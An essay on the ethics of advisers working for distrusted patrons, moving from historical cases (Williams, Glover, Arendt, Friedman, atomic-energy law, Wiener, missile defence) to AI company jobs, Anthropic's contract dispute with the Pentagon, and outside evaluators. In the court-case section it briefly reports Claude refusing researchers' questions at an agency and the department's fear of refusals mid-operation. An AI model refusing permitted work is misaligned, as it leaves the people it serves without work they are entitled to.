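A critic can reply that George is protecting his conscience at the expense of the weapons' victims. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* asks whether it is reasonable to object strongly to killing people without objecting as strongly to their being killed. Williams answers a similar charge against Jim by saying that calling a refusal to shoot squeamish already assumes the utilitarian view. George could give the same answer, but it does not settle how much harm he would have to prevent before he should take the job.

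The utilitarian case also depends on the older chemist's prediction that a rival will take the job if George refuses. Suppose the rival would do 10 units of harm in the job and George would do 6. If George refuses and the rival takes the job with probability *r*, the expected harm is 10*r*, so accepting reduces harm only if *r* is above 0.6. Even if *r* is 1, accepting prevents 4 units of harm only if the rival does not find similar work in another laboratory.

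### Glover on making no difference

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", examined the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. Most people would not take this excuse seriously from a contract killer or a death camp guard, but anyone who thinks that only consequences matter will find it hard to refute. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepted that an action that really makes no difference is not wrong, but thought people claim far too often that their actions make no difference.

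One mistake is to ignore small contributions to a harm. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, they return the next week and each take one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any villager this time, but the villagers still lose their entire lunches. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. In the same way, an official who writes one misleading paragraph in a long report is responsible for part of the deception.

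This does not settle George's case, since the rival would do the whole job, so Glover looks at side effects. If George refused, he might do more useful research elsewhere, while the rival might not look for useful research if he were turned down. Accepting could make weapons research more respectable among colleagues who trust George's judgment, while refusing on principle could make it slightly less respectable and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and deliberately worked slowly, he would have to deceive his employers every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life.

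Williams thought such effects were usually too small or uncertain to decide the matter, and that George's choice was not public enough to set an example. Glover agreed that they might not decide it for an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would matter much more. A well-known adviser should therefore be slower to join a patron he distrusts, even if he would also have more influence there.

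Glover also saw a danger in his conclusion, because if people believed that harmful work was acceptable whenever somebody else would do it, many would persuade themselves that somebody would. He considered whether it might be better if few people knew about the exception. An adviser who relies on it should at least ask who would probably replace him and how he knows.

### Arendt and the lesser evil

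Many German officials said after 1945 that they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. The political theorist Hannah Arendt rejected this defence in her 1964 lecture "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship". She warned that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also argued that governments use such choices to get people used to crimes. The Nazis introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and people accepted each one because they feared that refusing would make matters worse, until nothing worse was possible.

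Arendt thought that the people who refused to take part had asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards, rather than trying to calculate the outcome. A dictator needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, so she preferred to say that these people supported him rather than obeyed him. She accepted that people with no power could not be blamed for failing to stop him.

Bernhard Lösener's career is a test case for her argument. He dealt with racial policy at the German interior ministry and helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which took citizenship rights from Jews. He wanted to exempt people with two Jewish grandparents. The regulations that followed exempted most of them, but not those who belonged to a Jewish congregation or had married a Jew. Most of those exempted in Germany survived the war. Lösener asked to leave his post in December 1941, after learning that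 Jews deported from Berlin had been massacred.

In an account published in 1961, Lösener said that he had stayed to protect these people. If his arguments secured the exemption, he helped save many lives, and resigning in 1935 would have saved nobody. But other officials had their own reasons to support the exemption, including fear of losing soldiers and angering non-Jewish relatives. A precise definition also made it easier for officials to identify whom to persecute. Lösener also had good reason after the war to exaggerate his resistance.

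The case for the lesser evil is strongest when an adviser can secure a large and definite benefit, such as an exemption written into law. Arendt's objection is more persuasive when a patron moves in small steps and the adviser only hopes to influence the next one. Such an adviser is close to Thomson's effectiveness trap. He cannot rely on his own sense of when things have gone too far, because it changes with each step he accepts.

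### How complicit was Friedman?

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offered a way to grade such cases in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their examples is the aid effort in refugee camps outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. Militias that had taken part in the killing controlled many of the camps and stole supplies. The aid kept refugees alive but also helped the militias, and the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew.

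Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from joint wrongdoing. Conspirators plan or commit a wrong together, while a complicit person contributes to a wrong that someone else commits. How much blame he deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much he contributes, and whether he acts voluntarily and knows, or should know, what he is contributing to. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse, but a person can be complicit without sharing it. They think complicity can be justified overall, for instance when more people would die if he left.

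Critics accused Milton Friedman of complicity with Pinochet. He replied in *Newsweek* in 1976 that he profoundly disagreed with Chile's political system but saw nothing wrong in giving its government economic advice. He compared himself to a doctor helping a government end a plague. His contribution looks different depending on which wrong he is accused of contributing to.

| | The killing and torture of opponents | Imposing the shock on people who could not oppose it |
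|---|---|---|
| **Seriousness** | Extreme | Disputed, since a democracy might also cut spending |
| **Contribution** | Small and indirect | Moderate at most: he gave advice and prestige, but Pinochet had already prepared the change |
| **Knowledge** | He knew the regime was repressive | He knew, and expected some hardship |
| **Shared purpose** | None | He wanted the cuts, but not the ban on opposition |

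On this evidence, Friedman deserves little blame for the repression and somewhat more for how Pinochet imposed the shock. Sergio de Castro contributed more, because he helped write the programme and then ran economic policy for years.

Friedman's plague is a better comparison than Plato's patient, because a doctor who refuses to treat a plague punishes people who did not choose their ruler. But Letelier charged that the economic policies depended on silencing workers. Friedman's comparison does not answer that charge, because ending a plague does not normally require a government to silence the sick.

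### When the patron is right to refuse

An adviser's aims are sometimes worse than the patron's, though the arguments so far assume they are better. In March 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed staging attacks, including a fake terror campaign in Florida, and blaming them on Cuba to justify an invasion. The Kennedy administration rejected the plan. Quillette describes Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's chief strategist in 2017, as having his own plans for America and hoping to use the president to carry them out. Voters had elected Trump, not Bannon, and Trump was entitled to dismiss him.

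Experts can also overestimate how far their knowledge extends. Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, recalls Plato's complaint about craftsmen who thought their skill could solve more problems than it could. He sees the same illusion among AI scientists, who rely heavily on data, formal methods and the idea that being rational means optimising something. Being able to estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist does not qualify a researcher to decide how much medical progress a country should give up to reduce that risk.

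In January 2021, President Emmanuel Macron's scientific advisers favoured another lockdown. He refused because he also had to consider schooling, jobs and people's mental health. According to Quillette, the head of his scientific council stopped recommending restrictions because he felt that his recommendations made Macron less likely to adopt them. In April, as hospitals filled, Macron imposed a lockdown. He may have waited too long, but the scientists could not have determined from science alone how many weeks of school were worth a given number of infections.

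This defence has limits. An election gives a government authority over questions that voters can see and judge, so an adviser who loses an open argument with an elected government has good reason to accept the result. He has less reason to accept it if the government secretly drops a safeguard, because voters then cannot judge that decision. He also has less reason if the government endangers foreigners, who often suffer most from decisions about war but cannot vote.

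### Whether to work at an AI company

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, supports some of these jobs. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, it calls them an important option for people who want to reduce the risk, but warns that their impact is hard to assess and could be substantially harmful, and that people should probably avoid some roles. It adds that people can do useful safety work even if their company makes the world more dangerous overall. Inside the company, they may have stronger models, more computing power and better access to the systems they want to make safer.

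Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Nate Soares runs, gave the opposite answer in June 2025. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, he considers the argument that someone should be inside to sound the alarm if AI is about to escape control. He is sympathetic but doubts it would work. Companies worried about leaks will probably share the most important information only with senior staff, and restrict it further as the stakes rise. An insider also has only one chance to raise the alarm, and needs evidence clear enough to act on.

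The employees' letter of July 2026 partly answers him. More than a thousand insiders warned together, so none of them had to risk everything on one disclosure. But they warned of a general danger that outsiders had already described. Nobody knows whether a junior employee would learn of a specific emergency in time, or whether the public would believe her.

Other critics worry about how the job changes the people who take it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks nobody should work for these companies. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* took no position on that, but suspected people underestimate how much money and prestige will change their views. The commenter added that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. It can be true of a few people, especially senior ones, but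 a new employee has little reason to assume she will be one of them.

George's problem also appears in this debate. A reader of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked whether critics would really prefer AI companies to employ no safety researchers and, if not, whether they wanted the companies to hire less capable or less worried people. One reply was that the answer depends on what "work on safety" means. If the work would prevent serious accidents, an able and worried person should probably do it. If it mainly makes a product easier to sell or the company look responsible, a less able replacement might do less harm.

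Some people have lost faith in a particular patron. Daniel Kokotajlo said in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. Jan Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month, so he had not given up on working inside AI companies.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in late 2025 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In a public explanation, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined to help shape the character of Anthropic's models, which he thought was important work whether or not the company should exist.

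Carlsmith's reasoning is easier to defend for his job than for one that makes models more capable. An engineer who speeds up development contributes directly to the danger she fears, and her main excuse is that somebody else would do it. A safety researcher can point to a benefit from her own work, but only if the company uses it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had able researchers and a public promise of computing power, but by most accounts it did not get what it needed.

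## What has kept conditions attached to a proposal

OpenAI's safety researchers had only the company's promise of computing power. An adviser who wants more than a promise needs something that will hurt the patron if it breaks its word. Advisers have tried changing the law, refusing to help, appealing to a second audience, writing limits into contracts and relying on independent checks.

### Civilian control of atomic energy

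A condition written into law can outlast the patron's interest in it, because the law binds successors and usually takes a public vote to change. But the adviser has to persuade a legislature and cannot control what else it puts in the law.

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill on atomic energy that the War Department had drafted. It would have created a part-time commission on which military officers could serve, and set long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. May at first allowed one day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, but many younger scientists feared that it would leave the army in charge of their research. They formed associations at the Manhattan Project's laboratories and lobbied in Washington. May had to reopen the hearings, and Szilard testified against the bill. Truman then withdrew his support,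 and a Senate committee under Brien McMahon, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, wrote a different bill.

The resulting Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of the country's nuclear materials and weapons plants. When the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, Truman refused. Bridger considers civilian control the only one of the scientists' main political goals that they partly achieved. They had advantages Szilard had lacked a year earlier, since they could speak in public and Congress had not yet made up its mind.

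The tradeoff was strict secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was still working on the bill. The final Act restricted information about making bombs and nuclear fuel, whoever had discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. It also required the commission to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would see such information, and the commission applied that test to Oppenheimer in 1954.

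The scientists had won their condition that civilians control the bomb, but this did little for those who wanted to limit the number of bombs. The American stockpile grew from about nine in 1946 to about 300 in 1950.

Illinois passed a narrower law in 2026 that will require audits of large AI developers from 2028. The Atomic Energy Act moved decisions to a new body, while an audit leaves them with the company and reports its behavior to others. The Illinois law is firmer than the audit promised in the White House accord because a developer cannot simply abandon it. But developers have until 2028 to lobby for changes, and Congress could replace the law with a weaker federal rule. The law also does not guarantee that the audits will be honest.

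### Wiener and the missile builder

An adviser who refuses to help withholds both his work and his name from the patron. The mathematician Norbert Wiener spent part of the Second World War studying how to predict an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. After Hiroshima he wrote, in a letter that Bridger quotes, that he did not know how to publish without helping "the strongest hands", and that he did not like the strongest hands of the time.

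A Boeing scientist working on guided missiles asked Wiener for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that he would not publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

The refusal had no visible effect on missiles, and Wiener did not expect it to. He admitted that Boeing could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, and called his refusal a "pro forma" protest. The report came out as a book in 1949. Boeing's Bomarc anti-aircraft missile entered service ten years later.

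Withholding future work could have had more effect, because nobody else had it yet. But Wiener was one person in a large field. Bridger reports that Wiener, Szilard and a few others moved into subjects such as biology and medicine, while most physicists and chemists refused to do so. Einstein praised Wiener's stand and said it would help if all the country's prominent scientists did the same, but they did not. Wiener gave up military support for his research and any chance of influencing the missile programme from inside.

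He started a public argument about what scientists owe to people their work might harm. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos was secret, so it could not start one. Most members of Axon's ethics board resigned together and in public, and their resignations did stop a project.

### Missile defence before Congress

George Ball kept his objections to the Vietnam War inside the government. An adviser has more power if he can also speak to people who control the money.

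In January 1967 President Johnson asked several past and present science advisers whether missiles could defend the country against a Soviet nuclear attack. They said no. That September his administration announced a smaller system, Sentinel, to defend against China. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both advised the government for years, made the argument public in a March 1968 article in *Scientific American*. They explained that an attacker could confuse the defence with decoys, or explode a warhead high in the atmosphere to blind its radar. The two men could publish this without revealing secrets, because any competent enemy would know the physics.

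The army planned to put some of the nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities, and local scientists helped residents organise against them. In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and shifted its main purpose to protecting missile silos far from the cities. Several former presidential science advisers testified against it in the Senate that spring. In August an amendment to stop it failed in the Senate on a 50–50 vote.

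In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build no more than two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The scientists probably contributed by making a larger American system hard to fund. But Nixon also wanted Safeguard as something to trade, and he would have had less to offer if the scientists had won the 1969 vote. The Soviet government had its own reasons to avoid an expensive race.

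Public argument also had drawbacks. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who supported the Safeguard missile defense system, accused its opponents of miscalculating how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely agreed with him. Bridger writes that after Nixon dismantled the White House advisory system, presidents often expected their science advisers to rubber-stamp decisions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

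### Anthropic's limits on military use

A company that sells access to an AI model keeps the model, unlike Arrow's seller of an idea. It can write conditions into the contract and cut off a customer who breaks them. Anthropic is more a supplier than an adviser, but it tried to attach conditions this way when dealing with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

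Talks between Anthropic and the department collapsed over the winter. According to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, used two laws to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government could then stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

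| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Whose interference the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The laws' different wording explains most of the split, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) shows. The courts also disagreed about the department's motive, although they had the same facts and record. In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She left the department free to stop buying Claude, a distinction that Popular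 AI considers the main point of the ruling (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government no longer claimed that the company could alter the special version of Claude after delivering it. But the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and might send updates. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required hostile intent.

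The department had a serious reason to reject Anthropic's terms. Elected leaders and their commanders decide how to fight within the law, and they cannot easily plan around a tool whose maker may object halfway through. That is a reason to buy from another company, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave CNBC a reason to go further. He asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers" and argued that if Claude's terms forbid weapons work, contractors who depend on it are a risk too. He described the limits as covering weapons development and battlefield management, far more than the two uses Anthropic reportedly ruled out.

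On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court rules otherwise, the department can exclude Anthropic under the second law but not the first.

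Anthropic's conditions held, but only for Claude. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for war or for the things Anthropic refused to do, but the department can still do those things with another company's model. Anthropic lost military business and spent most of the year in court. It could afford this because it had just gone public at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller supplier might have given in. The break also caused difficulties for the department. CNBC reported that it had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, which suggests that it could not replace them at once.

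### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A condition in a law or contract does little if nobody knows whether the patron is keeping it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied how to get honest reports from auditors. Gujarat, India, required private firms to audit plants with high pollution potential each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution readings risked losing the next job.

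The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half in a new scheme and left the others under the old one. In the new scheme, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

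Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke. Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so better incentives changed how the same auditors reported.

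The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The new scheme also cost more per audit because it required proper measurements and repeat visits. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. Its old system is a warning for Illinois because those audits were also compulsory.

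### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The September promise that Altman matched was to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Both companies had started providing this access by mid-November, on different terms.

| | Gujarat's new scheme | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
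|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects?** | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Who pays?** | A central pool | Donors; METR accepts no payment from the company | Donors, in METR's case |
| **Who may publish?** | Auditors report to the regulator | METR, after redactions it can publicly dispute | The assessors, on terms agreed with OpenAI |

The selection of evaluators differs most from the arrangement in Gujarat, which used random assignment. Each AI company chooses its evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor. METR acknowledged the resulting pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, explaining that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected which redactions it contested. Gyges adds that some of its staff have close social ties to company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. Random assignment would be harder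 here than in Gujarat because few groups can do the work. But a public body could still choose among the qualified groups, so an evaluator would not need the company's goodwill to get its next assignment.

METR's funding arrangement looks better because it relies on donations, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.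 Accenture is too large to depend on one customer, but it still has an interest in keeping the partnership.

Anthropic made the largest concession on publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Only evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions from those at the higher two. Six METR employees have the highest level, which gives them office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

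An earlier METR assessment, separate from the September promise, shows how much redactions can matter. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. METR disclosed that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The same evidence could both inform the public and speed up the race. A second evaluator with equal access could repeat parts of the work without publishing the details, as the engineers did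 in Gujarat.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, whereas Gujarat's old auditors rarely reported such unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

OpenAI's first agreements are narrower. They cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models behave and how to detect bad behaviour. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's agreement runs for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

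Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If someone contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. The terms do fall short, because a pilot of six weeks or four months is not ongoing access, and an employee can normally speak to colleagues without permission.

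Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if staff think they could be fired for talking.

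Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant. METR and the others can publish a warning, but they cannot delay a model's release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. For now, a bad report hurts a company that breaks a safety promise only as far as customers, investors, employees or legislators react to it.

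### Matching the arrangement to the problem

An adviser's choice depends on how he expects the patron to depart from the proposal.

| Arrangement | Mechanism it counters | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Partial adoption, when the patron would drop a condition | Legislators who want the condition and officials who enforce it |
| Refusal | Repurposing and legitimation, by withholding the work and the name | Advisers who are hard to replace, or who refuse together |
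| A second audience | The effectiveness trap, by giving advisers influence that does not depend on the patron's favour | Another body with power over money or votes |
| Contract terms | Repurposing, by forbidding particular uses | A supplier that can survive losing the patron's business |
| Independent checking | Decoupling, and the patron's choice of friendly advisers | Checkers the patron neither chooses nor pays, and a penalty for bad results |
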